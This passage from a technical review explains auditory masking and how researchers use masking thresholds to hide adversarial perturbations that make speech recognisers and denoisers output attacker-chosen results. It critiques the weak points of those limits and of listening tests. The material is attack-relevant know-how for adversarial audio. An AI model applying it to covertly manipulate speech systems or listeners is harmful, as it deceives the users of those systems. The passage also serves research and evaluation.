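| 1,000 | 8.5 | 162 | 133 |
| 4,000 | 17.3 | 685 | 456 |
| 8,000 | 21.3 | 1,706 | 888 |

Speech sampled 16,000 times a second covers about 21 Barks, and the upper half of its frequency range, from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz, takes up only four. Bark bands and ERBs differ most at the extremes, where the Bark band is nearly three times as wide at 100 Hz and nearly twice as wide at 8,000 Hz. A model with wider bands predicts that a speech component masks sounds further away in frequency, so it tends to permit more added sound than a model built on ERBs.

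### Masking spreads upwards

Masking extends beyond the edge of a critical band. To find out how far, experimenters hold the masker fixed and measure the threshold of a tone at many frequencies around it. *Psychoacoustics* reproduces a set of these curves by Egan and Hake, who used a narrow band of noise centred at 410 Hz as the masker, at levels from 20 to 80 dB SPL.

In curves of this type, masking falls by 55 to 240 dB per octave at frequencies below the masker. Half an octave down from 410 Hz, at about 290 Hz, even the gentlest of these slopes reduces masking by more than 27 dB. At frequencies above the masker, the slope is shallower, and more so as the masker gets louder. Painter and Spanias describe a rough triangular version for audio coders that falls by 25 dB per Bark below the masker and 10 dB per Bark above it.

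Near the masker's frequency, a 10 dB increase in the masker raises the threshold of the tone by about 10 dB. At much higher frequencies, the threshold rises faster. Increasing the 410 Hz masker from 70 to 80 dB SPL raised the thresholds of tones between about 1,300 and 2,000 Hz by more than 10 dB. Researchers call this faster rise the upward spread of masking.

Masking favours an attacker who adds sound at frequencies above the strongest parts of the speech. Turning up the playback by 10 dB raises the speech and the perturbation equally. But if the perturbation is well above a strong, low-frequency part of the speech, its masked threshold may rise by more than 10 dB, which hides it better than before. In a silent pause, the same change brings an inaudible perturbation 10 dB closer to being heard, or raises an audible one 10 dB further above the threshold. A listener who turns up the volume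 to find noise should therefore listen to the pauses.

### Noise hides a tone better than a tone hides noise

Nave, in the online physics text *HyperPhysics*, finds that measured curves for masking by pure tones do not agree well with a calculation that assumes people notice an added sound once it raises the overall level by 1 dB. An unrelated sound raises the level by that much when it is about 6 dB weaker than the masker.

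How badly the guess fails depends on the type of masker. Painter and Spanias give examples of the main combinations:

| Masker | Added sound | Added sound just masked when weaker by | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 90 Hz wide, centred at 410 Hz, 80 dB SPL | Tone at 410 Hz | 4 dB | −5 to 5 dB |
| Tone at 1,000 Hz, 80 dB SPL | Noise one critical band wide, centred at 1,000 Hz | 24 dB | 21 to 28 dB |

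A negative value means the noise hid a tone stronger than itself. The two examples differ by 20 dB, so a noise masker hides a hundred times as much energy as a tone masker at the same level. The figures for tones hiding noise come from fewer studies.

The difference probably comes from fluctuations. A steady tone has a constant level. Adding noise that is 24 dB weaker raises the average energy by less than 0.02 dB, which nobody could hear. But the noise drifts in and out of phase with the tone, so the combined level varies by roughly half a decibel either way. Noise already fluctuates a lot, so adding a faint tone changes its pattern much less noticeably. Goldstein and Hall (1995), in *Peak detection for auditory sound discrimination*, argue similarly that the ear detects peaks in the fluctuating output of its filters, and that this adequately explains the asymmetry R. Hellman reported in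 1972.

*Noise power fluctuations and the masking of sine signals* provides evidence that fluctuations contribute to masking. It compared ordinary random noise with noise constructed to have almost no fluctuations in power. The steady noise masked a tone about 5 dB less than the ordinary noise when both were narrower than a critical band, but equally well when both were wider. The proposed explanation is that the ear's own filtering puts fluctuations back into broad steady noise. A model that uses only the energy in each band would predict equal masking from the two narrow noises and be wrong by about 5 dB for one of them.

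According to Painter and Spanias, Joseph Hall has also shown that the relative bandwidths of the two sounds can explain the asymmetry. Calculations from energy alone may therefore be valid only when the masker's bandwidth is at least as wide as that of the sound it hides. When the added sound has the wider bandwidth, the calculation should also account for the fluctuations.

This matters for speech because speech contains both types of masker. An "s" is close to noise, and it can hide a whistle nearly as strong as itself in the same band. A vowel is a series of harmonics, so it masks added hiss poorly, as a tone does. Listeners can pick out only about the lowest five to eight harmonics of a complex tone, because the higher ones are too close together for the auditory filters to separate. For a voice with a pitch of 120 Hz, the separable harmonics end between about 600 and 960 Hz. Above that,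 several harmonics share a filter and combine to produce fluctuations, which makes the vowel less tone-like to the ear, so the 24 dB figure is probably too strict there.

For noise masked by other noise, Painter and Spanias cite a study of the smallest audible differences in the intensity of wide-band noise. It implies a gap of nearly 26 dB, but they warn that the result depends on the phase relationship between the two sounds. Adding an exact copy of the masker, 26 dB weaker and in phase with it, raises the overall level by about 0.4 dB, whereas adding equally weak but unrelated noise raises it by only 0.01 dB. The 26 dB figure may therefore not apply to a perturbation whose waveform is unrelated to the speech.

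### Masking before and after a sound

A loud sound also hides fainter sounds that come shortly after it, which researchers call forward masking. They measure it with very brief tones at various delays after the masker ends. In the data in *Psychoacoustics*, masking in decibels falls linearly with the logarithm of the delay and reaches zero after 100 to 200 milliseconds, whatever its initial strength. For example, if a vowel raises the threshold by 30 dB at 10 milliseconds after its end and by nothing at 160 milliseconds, the masking falls by 7.5 dB with each doubling of the delay and is down to 15 dB at 40 milliseconds. Painter and Spanias give a wider range for the total duration, from 50 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the masker's strength and duration.

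Making speech louder increases masking less after the sound ends than during it. Raising the masker by 10 dB may raise the threshold of a later tone by only 3 dB. A longer masker also masks later sounds more, at least up to a duration of 50 milliseconds.

A masker can also hide a sound that comes *before* it, but this backward masking is much shorter and less certain. Significant masking tends to last only 1 or 2 milliseconds, and Painter and Spanias cite a study at Thomson Consumer Electronics in which the threshold 2 milliseconds before the masker was 25 dB lower than during it. Practised listeners often show little or no backward masking. *Psychoacoustics* suggests that the larger effects in unpractised listeners may reflect confusion between the faint sound and the masker. If so, listeners can learn through training to hear sounds that were masked at first.

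Masking may be as much as 10 dB stronger just after a masker starts, so a tone that begins then can be especially hard to hear.

Speech masks an added sound for longer after a word ends than before the next word begins. In a half-second gap between phrases, the end of the last word provides some masking for the first 100 or 200 milliseconds, and the next word provides almost none until it begins. By the figures in *Psychoacoustics*, that leaves about 300 milliseconds in which only the background noise and the threshold in quiet can keep an added sound from being heard.

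### The 13 dB demonstration

Johnston and Brandenburg's "13 dB miracle" combined several of these findings by comparing two noisy versions of the same music, both at an SNR of 13.6 dB. Robert Harley, a writer for the magazine *Stereophile*, heard it at a workshop of the Audio Engineering Society's convention in New York in October 1993. He writes in *Robert Harley on Noise/Mask Ratios* that the presenters played the clean music first as a reference, then the version with steady white noise, then the version with noise shaped to follow the music. He found the difference between the two noisy versions "vast".

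Anyone can check this by ear, since the web page to which Slaney points holds samples of about 30 seconds each.

A simplified example shows how noises with equal SNRs can differ in this way. Suppose the music has a level of 70 dB in a low band and 40 dB in a high band of the same width in hertz. An SNR of 13.6 dB allows about 56.4 dB of noise in total. White noise splits equally between the bands, at 53.4 dB in each. It is 16.6 dB weaker than the music in the low band but 13.4 dB stronger in the high band, where a listener hears it as hiss. If the noise is instead shaped like the music, with 56.4 dB in the low band and 26.4 dB in the high band, the total is practically unchanged, but the music is 13.6 dB stronger than the noise in both bands.

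Real shaping has to go further than that, because a tone-like band needs a larger margin than a noise-like one. The 13.6 dB is an overall figure, dominated by the bands with the most energy, and a margin of that size would not make noise inaudible in every band.

The presenters also showed a display that compared the noise with a computed masking threshold in 27 bands. The white noise was well above the threshold and the shaped noise was below it. This agrees with what Harley heard, but the display is weaker evidence than the listening because the shaped noise had presumably been designed with a similar model. *PEAQ* (Thiede, Treurniet and colleagues, 2000), a paper Brandenburg co-wrote on an international standard for measuring audio quality, uses the same demonstration to explain why the overall level of distortion is a poor guide to the quality of compressed audio. The argument applies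 equally to a perturbation that an attacker shapes.

### Differences between listeners

Published thresholds are averages, usually over many young people with normal hearing. A sound at the average threshold is therefore above the individual thresholds of many of those listeners. Normal thresholds range up to 20 dB to either side of the average, so two listeners with normal hearing may differ at some frequency by up to 40 dB, a factor of 10,000 in energy.

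Age adds to the differences in what listeners can hear. Young children can often hear tones as high as 20,000 Hz, while for most adults the threshold rises rapidly above about 15,000 Hz. Both frequencies are above the 8,000 Hz limit of ordinary speech files, but *Psychoacoustics* notes that age generally affects high frequencies much more than low ones, and that people also differ more from each other at high frequencies. A panel of older listeners might miss a faint hiss at 6,000 Hz that a panel of students would report.

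Clinics express hearing loss in decibels of hearing level (dB HL), where zero is the average threshold of healthy young listeners at each frequency. Someone with a threshold of 40 dB HL at 1,000 Hz can hear a tone there only if it is at least 40 dB above that average, while someone with a threshold of −10 dB HL is 10 dB more sensitive than average. The 3,300 Hz tone in the earlier headphone example was 25 dB above the average threshold, but for someone with a 40 dB loss at that frequency, it would be 15 dB below threshold.

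Such a hearing loss matters most in pauses. During speech, according to the power spectrum model, detection depends on the ratio between the perturbation and the speech within one auditory filter, and a loss that weakens both equally does not change this ratio. If the loss also widens the filters, more of the speech gets through to mask the perturbation. Painter and Spanias describe the ratio needed for detection as constant for a given listener, but not across listeners.

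Practice also affects what people can hear. In a test described in *Psychoacoustics*, musicians were much better than non-musicians at picking out single components of a complex tone. A later experiment found no difference in auditory filter width between the two groups, so the musicians had apparently learned to make better use of the same information. A masking threshold measured on one group of listeners may therefore be too high for people more practised at listening for small differences, even if their ears are no more sensitive.

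## How a masking threshold is computed and used as a limit

Engineers who compress music have long needed formulas based on masking data, because a coder must calculate many times a second how much rounding noise the music will mask. The MPEG-1 standard of 1993, from which the MP3 format comes, includes a procedure for this called psychoacoustic model 1. According to the textbook section *5.7 EXAMPLE CODEC PERCEPTUAL MODEL*, the procedure calculates the largest amount of rounding noise in each critical band that should stay inaudible. Qin and colleagues adapted it to limit adversarial perturbations of speech, and several later studies start from their version.

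### From samples to a threshold

The calculation begins with the short-time spectrum. For each window of $N=2{,}048$ samples, with $s_x(k)$ the Fourier transform at bin $k$, the level in decibels is

$$p_x(k)=10\log_{10}\left|\frac{s_x(k)}{N}\right|^2$$

At 16,000 samples a second this gives 1,025 bins between 0 and 8,000 Hz, spaced 7.8 Hz apart.

These levels have no connection yet to sound in a room, whereas the hearing data are in dB SPL. Qin and colleagues bridge the gap by shifting the whole spectrum so that its highest bin sits at 96 dB, and they shift the perturbation's spectrum by the same amount:

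$$\bar p_x(k)=96-\max_k p_x(k)+p_x(k)$$

$$\bar p_\delta(k)=96-\max_k p_x(k)+p_\delta(k)$$

The 96 dB figure is about the range of a 16-bit sample, since $20\log_{10}65{,}536\approx96$. As printed, the formula takes the maximum over the frequencies in a single window, which would make a pause count as being as loud as a vowel. In the earlier example of a vowel with an RMS amplitude of 3,000 and a pause with one of 10, the computed levels of the background noise and the perturbation in the pause would both rise by about 50 dB. The threshold in quiet would not change, so a perturbation too faint to hear could count as far above it. The calculations below assume that the maximum is taken over the whole clip, which avoids this problem.

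The next step is to find the maskers, the components of the speech strong enough to hide others. A frequency bin counts as a masker if it is at least as strong as both its neighbours, reaches the threshold in quiet at its frequency (given by Terhardt's formula), and has nothing stronger within half a Bark. The last condition excludes many of a voice's high-frequency harmonics. Half a Bark is about 340 Hz near 4,000 Hz, so if a voice has a pitch of 120 Hz, only the strongest of several neighbouring harmonics counts.

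A steady tone that falls exactly on one bin also shows up in the two bins beside it, 6 dB lower, because of how the window fades at its edges. Qin and colleagues therefore add the power of the three bins. A peak of 68.2 dB with neighbours at 62.2 dB becomes a masker of 70 dB.

Each masker then produces a threshold of its own. For a masker with level $P$ at position $b_m$ on the Bark scale, the threshold at position $b$ is

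$$T(b)=P-6.025-0.275\,b_m+S(b-b_m)$$

where the spreading function $S$ has two slopes:

$$S(d)=\begin{cases}27\,d & d\le0\\ \left[-27+0.37\max(P-40,\,0)\right]d & d>0\end{cases}$$

Below the masker's frequency, the threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark, whatever the masker's level. Above it, the threshold falls at the same rate for maskers of 40 dB or less and more gradually as the masker gets louder, which models the upward spread of masking.

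Finally, the program combines the thresholds from all the maskers with the threshold in quiet, $A(k)$:

$$\theta_x(k)=10\log_{10}\left[10^{A(k)/10}+\sum_m10^{T_m(k)/10}\right]$$

The text of the paper and its appendix are inconsistent about this step. The text justifies the addition by stating that masking is additive in the logarithmic domain, which would mean adding decibels, but the formula converts each threshold to power, adds the powers and converts back. Two maskers that each give a threshold of 45 dB together give 48 dB if one adds powers, and 90 dB if one adds decibels. The formula must be right, and it matches the MPEG-1 model, which also adds powers according to *5.7 EXAMPLE CODEC PERCEPTUAL MODEL*.

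### One masker worked through

For example, a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz is at 8.5 on the Bark scale. The constants in the appendix give an offset of $6.025+0.275\times8.5=8.4$ dB, so the threshold at the tone's own frequency is 61.6 dB. The upper slope is $-27+0.37\times30=-15.9$ dB per Bark. The threshold is 45.7 dB one Bark above the tone, at about 1,165 Hz, and 34.6 dB one Bark below it, at about 850 Hz. The threshold in quiet is 3 to 4 dB at these frequencies and adds almost nothing. The tone raises the threshold noticeably between about 700 and 1,800 Hz. Outside that range, the threshold is close to the threshold in quiet.

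The perturbation added in this example has two components. One is at 1,165 Hz with a level of 44 dB, which is 1.7 dB below the masking threshold there. The other is at 850 Hz with a level of 40 dB, which is 5.4 dB above the threshold. Only the quieter component exceeds the limit, a distinction that cannot be made with any waveform norm.

### An average penalty or a limit in every bin

Having a threshold doesn't settle how to enforce it. Qin and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that their program minimises. For each window, the penalty is

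$$\ell_\theta=\frac{1}{1025}\sum_{k=0}^{1024}\max\left\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\right\}$$

This kind of function is called a hinge because it is zero up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line. In the example, the component at 1,165 Hz contributes nothing and the one at 850 Hz contributes $5.4/1{,}025$, or about 0.005 dB.

Because the penalty averages the excess over 1,025 bins, a low penalty is weak evidence that a perturbation is inaudible. If one bin exceeds the threshold by 20 dB and the others satisfy it, the average excess is about 0.02 dB. A perturbation that exceeds the threshold by 0.02 dB in every bin gets about the same penalty. The first perturbation may contain a clear whistle, while the excess in the second is far too small to matter. Evaluations should therefore report the largest excess as well as the average.

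The average has another bias because the excess is computed in units of power. The appendix uses power instead of decibels because logarithms made the optimisation unstable. The same number of decibels over the threshold then adds a thousand times more to the average where the threshold is 30 dB higher. The 850 Hz component, 5.4 dB over, has an excess power of $10^{4.0}-10^{3.46}\approx7{,}100$. A tone of 20 dB at 1,000 Hz in a silent pause is 16.6 dB over the threshold in quiet, but its excess power is only about 98. Removing this tone therefore lowers the average much less, although a listener is more likely to hear it.

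The program must also balance the penalty against the success of the attack, so it minimises the recogniser's error on the target sentence plus $\alpha$ times the penalty. It starts $\alpha$ at 0.05. Every 20 rounds it multiplies $\alpha$ by 1.2 if the attack is working, and every 50 rounds it multiplies $\alpha$ by 0.8 if the attack is failing. This procedure does not force the penalty to zero, so the finished clip may exceed the threshold wherever the recogniser was hard to fool. Listeners could still tell many of the clips from the originals.

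A hard limit works the other way round, since the perturbation must satisfy the threshold and the attack may fail. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) use one in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, a study of programs that remove background noise from speech. After each step, their program looks at the perturbation's spectrum $\tilde\delta$ in every window $\tau$ and bin $\omega$, and scales down whatever is too strong:

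$$\tilde\delta_{\tau,\omega}\leftarrow\tilde\delta_{\tau,\omega}\times\min\left(1,\;10^{(\theta_{\tau,\omega}-\mathrm{PSD}(\delta)_{\tau,\omega})/20}\right)$$

PSD (power spectral density) here means the perturbation's level in decibels. A component 5.4 dB over the threshold shrinks to 0.54 of its amplitude, and one already below the threshold doesn't change. Levels aren't averaged across bins, so low levels in other bins can't offset an excess in one.

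Schwarzer and colleagues state that the result always satisfies the limit. This is true of the edited spectra, but neighbouring windows share samples, and a set of separately edited spectra usually doesn't correspond exactly to any waveform. When the program converts the spectra back into sound and analyses that sound again, it can slightly exceed the limit in places, so a careful test would measure the finished file.

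### Bins that the ear adds together

Both methods compare the perturbation with the threshold one bin at a time, but the ear doesn't separate frequencies 7.8 Hz apart. An auditory filter near 1,000 Hz is more than 100 Hz wide, and detection depends on the total that passes through it.

In the worked example, the critical band around 1,000 Hz is about 162 Hz wide and contains 21 of the bins. A perturbation passes the test if it exactly meets the threshold in each of these bins, from 61.6 dB in the middle down to about 48 dB at the lower edge and 54 dB at the upper. Its total level across the band is then 70.6 dB, so the model permits noise slightly stronger than the tone that is supposed to mask it. In the measurements that Painter and Spanias cite, a 1,000 Hz tone masked a critical band of noise only when the noise was about 24 dB weaker than the tone.

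The result also depends on the window length, which is unrelated to the listener. With 512-sample windows at the same sampling rate, the bins are 31 Hz apart and only five fall within the band. Their total is 64.8 dB, nearly 6 dB less. The MPEG-1 model uses a 512-point transform with bins 86 Hz apart, so one bin takes up most of a critical band at low frequencies, and it limits the noise energy in the whole band. The model discussed in *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding*, a tutorial review, also groups the bins into Bark-like bands before identifying maskers. Using finer bins and testing each one separately removes a safeguard that the coding models had.

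A single tone with noise packed around it is an extreme case. A perturbation that exceeds the threshold in a few bins and lies far below it elsewhere would gain little from this loophole, but some attacks come close to the extreme. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2022) raise all the already masked components of a recording to the threshold. They argue that the recording will sound the same because every component stays masked. By the calculation above, the raised components could be audible together even though each would be inaudible alone.

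### Playback level

Fixing the strongest bin at 96 dB assumes that the listener plays the clip at a volume where its strongest component reaches 96 dB SPL. The attacker doesn't know the listener's volume setting, and the model doesn't take it as an input.

The volume affects the components of a perturbation differently. The table applies Qin and colleagues' formulas to the two components from the example and to a third, a faint 0 dB tone at 1,000 Hz in a silent pause. The levels are those at the ear.

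| | Volume 20 dB lower | As the model assumes | Volume 20 dB higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking tone, 1,000 Hz | 50 dB | 70 dB | 90 dB |
| Component at 1,165 Hz | 24 dB | 44 dB | 64 dB |
| Threshold there | 18.5 dB | 45.7 dB | 73.1 dB |
| Result | 5.5 dB over | 1.7 dB under | 9.1 dB under |
| Component at 850 Hz | 20 dB | 40 dB | 60 dB |
| Threshold there | 15.0 dB | 34.6 dB | 54.6 dB |
| Result | 5.0 dB over | 5.4 dB over | 5.4 dB over |
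| Component in the pause, 1,000 Hz | −20 dB | 0 dB | 20 dB |
| Threshold there | 3.4 dB | 3.4 dB | 3.4 dB |
| Result | 23.4 dB under | 3.4 dB under | 16.6 dB over |

The louder setting makes the tone in the pause easily audible, but it also hides the component at 1,165 Hz better, because the upward spread of masking grows with level. The 20 dB increase gives the attacker an extra 7.4 dB for each Bark above the masker.

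Turning the volume down can therefore expose a perturbation too. The component at 1,165 Hz satisfies the threshold at the assumed level but fails it when the clip is 20 dB quieter. The effect is greatest for the strongest component of a clip, where the model assumes the most spreading. If that component is at 500 Hz and 96 dB SPL, its upper slope is only 6.3 dB per Bark, and it still gives a threshold of 57 dB five Barks higher, at about 1,200 Hz. If the listener plays the clip 30 dB lower, the component peaks at 66 dB SPL and the slope steepens to 17.4 dB per Bark. Its masking then ends well below 1,200 Hz, leaving only the threshold in quiet, about 3 dB. A perturbation that used the full 57 dB would now play at 27 dB SPL, roughly 25 dB too strong. Other components of the speech would normally mask some of it, but the model's assumption of loud playback is cautious only for pauses.

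Loudspeakers and rooms can also make a masked sound audible, because they strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. If a room weakens 1,000 Hz by 5 dB and leaves 1,165 Hz alone, the masker drops to 65 dB and its threshold at 1,165 Hz drops to 38.9 dB. The 44 dB component, which had been 1.7 dB under the threshold, is now 5.1 dB over it. Qin and colleagues defend using the clean recording's threshold for simulated rooms on the grounds that the room acts on the speech and the perturbation alike. That is true at any one frequency, but a masker and the sound it hides may be at different frequencies, so the room can change them by different amounts.

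### Timing and window length

The formulas use only the speech inside the current window. Qin and colleagues leave out temporal masking, which consists of forward and backward masking. Without forward masking, the limit is stricter than necessary just after a vowel.

The long window has the opposite effect. It lasts 128 milliseconds, and the calculation treats all sound within it as simultaneous. The MPEG-1 window lasts under 12 milliseconds at the compact disc rate of 44,100 samples a second. If an attacker places a short burst of noise 20 milliseconds before a word begins, the calculation will compare the two as though they sounded together in any window that contains both the burst and the start of the word. Measured backward masking lasts only 1 or 2 milliseconds, so a listener would hear the burst against silence.

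Overlapping windows give partial protection. A new window starts every 32 milliseconds, so one might end just as the word begins, with only the burst inside it. But the fade at the window's edge would reduce the burst to about 0.22 of its amplitude, so the program would measure its level as 13 dB lower than if the burst were in the middle. If that window ends more than 20 milliseconds before the word, it misses the burst. A shorter window would reduce the problem but give coarser frequency detail.

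### Phase

The threshold depends only on levels, not on phase, the position of each wave within its cycle. But when the perturbation falls on the same frequency as the speech, phase determines how much the combined level changes. At the frequency of a masking tone, the model allows a component 8.4 dB weaker than the tone. If the two waves line up, the combined tone is 2.8 dB stronger than the original. If they are opposed, it is 4.2 dB weaker, and if they are a quarter of a cycle apart, it is only 0.6 dB stronger. The model classes all three changes as inaudible, although listeners are much more likely to notice a change of 4 dB than one of 0.6 dB.

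In one version of their attack, Wu and Rajan changed the recording's levels, discarded its phases and estimated new ones with a standard iterative method. They found that this introduced distortion and gave different results from run to run, so in another version they kept the original phases.

A masking threshold also shares one of the faults of waveform norms. If the polarity of the 70 dB tone is reversed, the difference between the two versions is a 76 dB tone, which is 14 dB over the threshold, yet the listener will hear little or no change. Testing whether the original would hide $\delta$ treats the perturbation as a second sound played alongside the original, but the listener hears a single altered recording. The approach works well for hiss added to a vowel but badly for the delays, volume changes and polarity reversals that also defeat waveform norms.

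### A model made for coding noise

In coding models, noise-like maskers hide more than tone-like ones, as they do in the hearing experiments. Taghipour, Jaikumar and Edler compare ways of estimating how tone-like a signal is. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone, which errs towards a lower threshold. This is cautious for a noise-like sound such as "s" but changes little for a vowel. The offset of 8.4 dB at 1,000 Hz is still far smaller than the 24 dB measured for a tone hiding noise.

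*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) restored the distinction between tonal and noise-like maskers. This makes the model more detailed, but it should also raise the threshold where the speech is noise-like, and so allow larger perturbations. The paper compared an attack using this threshold with one that penalised the L2 norm of the perturbation, both against the same recogniser. The mean SNR was 7.1 dB with the masking threshold and 22.7 dB with the L2 penalty, so the perturbations limited by masking had about 36 times as much energy relative to the speech.

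Even so, the 25 listeners found the masked clips cleaner than the L2 clips. Each heard two clips of every kind. They called 36% of the masked clips clean, against 14% of the L2 clips and 82% of the originals. When they compared an original with its altered version, they called the two identical 44% of the time for the masked clips and never for the L2 clips. When both clips were the original, they did so 90% of the time. The percentages are approximate because the listeners were colleagues and friends of the researchers, used their own phones or computers, and in roughly a third of cases listened over loudspeakers. Still, the masked clips clearly ranked above the L2 clips, the reverse of their order by SNR. In many cases, listeners could still hear the perturbation shaped by the refined model.

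Part of the reason may be that an attacker uses the threshold differently from a coder. A coder produces rounding noise as a by-product and doesn't target the places where the masking model is wrong. An attacker's program searches over thousands of steps for changes that the formula allows. If the model overestimates masking by 10 dB in some part of the spectrum, a coder will put excess noise there only occasionally, but an optimiser may find that region and add noise up to the overestimated limit.

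### Lowering the threshold

Two earlier studies had found that listeners could detect perturbations shaped by thresholds of this type, so Schwarzer and colleagues lowered every threshold by 12 dB, which divides the permitted amplitude by four.

They also put the samples on a scale from −1 to 1 and converted them to dB SPL with a fixed rule, instead of setting the strongest bin to 96 dB. A quiet recording then gets lower thresholds than a loud one, as it would if both were played at the same volume setting, though that setting is still an assumption.

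They also added temporal masking. Each threshold carries over to later windows, decaying exponentially at 0.02 per millisecond for up to 100 milliseconds, and to earlier windows, decaying at 0.16 per millisecond for up to 20 milliseconds. Where several thresholds apply to the same bin, the program takes the highest. Each window is 512 samples long, and a new one starts every 256 samples (16 milliseconds). If the decay applies to the threshold in decibels, as seems likely, a threshold of 60 dB becomes 44 dB one window later, 32 dB two windows later and 23 dB three windows later, but under 5 dB one window earlier. Backward masking so computed makes almost no difference, which fits the hearing data.

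Schwarzer and colleagues tested the effect of these changes on a single clip of speech with reverberation and background noise 30 dB below the speech. They attacked Demucs, a denoising program, under five different limits and measured the damage with STOI (short-time objective intelligibility), an automatic score for how understandable speech is. Without an attack, a denoiser should raise the score or leave it about the same.

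| Limit on the perturbation | Shift of the threshold | Change in STOI |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value in the spectrum | none used | about −1.1 |
| L2 norm of the spectrum | none used | about −1.1 |
| Masking within each window only | −8.4 dB | about −1.1 |
| Masking within each window only, as in Qin and colleagues | 0 dB | about −1.4 |
| Masking within and between windows | −12 dB | about −1.1 |

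The researchers had adjusted the first three limits to do roughly as much damage as the last. Without temporal masking, the threshold had to be 3.6 dB higher for the same effect, so temporal masking raises the attacker's limit by roughly that much. The unshifted threshold did the most damage and, in the researchers' judgement, produced the most audible artefacts. They judged their own attack on a single clip, which can't show how general this is, but they have published the samples for others to hear.

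They also varied the shift. At −8 dB they heard crackling in a sample, which disappeared as they tightened the limit to −12 and −16 dB. For attacks that had to survive a simulated room, they relaxed the shift to −6 dB and heard slight crackling again.

The bin calculation suggests why a shift of this size helps. With 512-sample windows, noise that fills the critical band around the 70 dB tone can reach 64.8 dB. Lowering the threshold by 12 dB reduces this to 52.8 dB, about 17 dB weaker than the tone, and lowering it by 16 dB makes it 21 dB weaker. In published measurements of a tone hiding noise, this difference ranges from 21 to 28 dB. A correction that Schwarzer and colleagues chose by ear is therefore at the edge of the measured range. The agreement may be partly luck, since the calculation uses a single steady tone.

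The formal listening test used the strictest version, with a shift of −16 dB and faster decay after each sound. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers at an industrial laboratory took an ABX test, in which a listener hears two different clips, A and B, and must decide which one a third clip, X, matches. Guessing gives 50% correct answers on average. Each person judged 12 pairs of five-second clips, all with reverberation and with background noise 30 or 50 dB below the speech.

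Listeners answered correctly 59% of the time. Schwarzer and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for differences between people and between clips. It put the lower bound of the true rate at 47.8%, so they could not rule out guessing. They concluded that the perturbations were generally imperceptible, but noted that accuracy was higher for some people and some clips, and that a less conservative test might have found a significant difference.

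The result is encouraging for the lowered threshold but doesn't establish that the perturbation is inaudible. With 12 pairs, the method can't distinguish a group that hears nothing from one that hears the perturbation on a fifth of the trials and guesses on the rest, which would give 60%. The test also provides little evidence about the −12 dB setting used for most of the study's other results, or about dry recordings with silent pauses, where there is less sound to mask a perturbation.

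### Other recent versions

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* adds a tolerance of 0, 10, 20 or 40 dB to its masking threshold and applies a separate L2 limit. For the masker in the worked example, a tolerance of 10 dB would permit a component of 71.6 dB at the tone's own frequency, which is stronger than the tone. A tolerance of 40 dB would permit 101.6 dB, leaving the L2 limit as nearly the only constraint. The strictest setting of Schwarzer and colleagues is 56 dB lower than this one, yet both are called psychoacoustic masking. A claim that a perturbation respects a masking threshold therefore means little without the amount by which the threshold was shifted.

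*E2E-VGuard* (2025) alters voice recordings to stop speech synthesisers from copying them. It mentions both types of masking but, following an earlier system, uses only masking between frequencies, and it adds a term to make the perturbation less noticeable. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) attacks detectors of synthetic singing and takes the simpler approach of confining its changes to the frequency bands where the singing has the most energy. This keeps the perturbation out of the quiet parts of the spectrum, but how much a strong band masks also depends on whether it is tone-like or noise-like.

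## Rating tests of perturbed audio

A masking threshold predicts what listeners will fail to hear, and one way to check the prediction is to play them the perturbed audio. The first researchers to limit an adversarial perturbation with such a threshold used a rating test called MUSHRA (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor), in which people rate the sound quality of several versions of a clip. Engineers designed MUSHRA to compare audio coders, so it measures something slightly different from whether anyone can hear a change.

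### How a MUSHRA test works

The International Telecommunication Union's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) sets out the rules. For each clip, the listener gets the original, labelled as such, and a set of unlabelled versions. One of these is a second copy of the original, called the hidden reference. At least two are anchors, which are deliberately degraded copies, including one with everything above 3,500 Hz removed and one with everything above 7,000 Hz removed. The rest are the versions under test. The listener switches between them all at will and scores each unlabelled version from 0 to 100, on a scale divided into five equal parts, from "bad" to "excellent".

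Experimenters then discard the scores of unreliable listeners, meaning anyone who rates the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the clips, or the 7,000 Hz anchor above 90 on more than 15%. In a test with nine clips, two such ratings are enough to exclude a listener. The 7,000 Hz anchor is of little use for speech files that stop at 8,000 Hz, and studies of adversarial audio have tended to build their own anchors.

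If listeners consistently give the hidden reference 100 and an altered clip 85, they can hear a difference. A high average is harder to interpret. An average of 90 could mean that everyone noticed a slight flaw and gave the clip 90, or that four-fifths of the listeners heard nothing and gave it 100 while the rest gave it 50. When differences are small, the exclusion rule also makes the perturbation look more audible than it was. Listeners who can't tell the original from the altered clip may mark one of them down at random, and the rule excludes those who often mark down the original but keeps those who mark down the altered clip.

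The ITU recommends MUSHRA only for medium and large impairments, and another test for small ones. MUSHRA scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80. If most are between 80 and 100, the test may be invalid, perhaps because the listeners were inexperienced or the clips too easy. An inaudible perturbation would score close to 100, where the method is least reliable. A finding of no difference counts only if the experimenters show that their test was sensitive enough to reveal one.

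Scores aren't comparable across tests either. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) ran a crowdsourced MUSHRA test in which the untouched recordings averaged only 80.49 and a very heavily compressed anchor averaged 53.21. An altered clip that scored 80 in that test would have rated about the same as the untouched recordings, but the same score would indicate an audible flaw in a test where listeners nearly always give the original 100.

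### A limit taken from MP3 coding

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their masking thresholds from MP3 compression. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, and wanted it to output a sentence of their choice. For each time window $t$ and frequency bin $k$, they compared the threshold $H(t,k)$ with the level of the change they had made to the spectrum,

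$$D(t,k)=20\log_{10}\frac{|S(t,k)-M(t,k)|}{\max_{t,k}|S|}$$

where $S$ is the spectrum of the original and $M$ that of the altered recording. (This formula puts the loudest bin of the original at 0 dB, while the thresholds belong to a scale that tops out at 95 dB, so the program presumably adds 95 dB before it compares them.) The difference $\Phi=H-D$ is the headroom left in that bin. With a threshold of 40 dB and a change of 35 dB, it is 5 dB.

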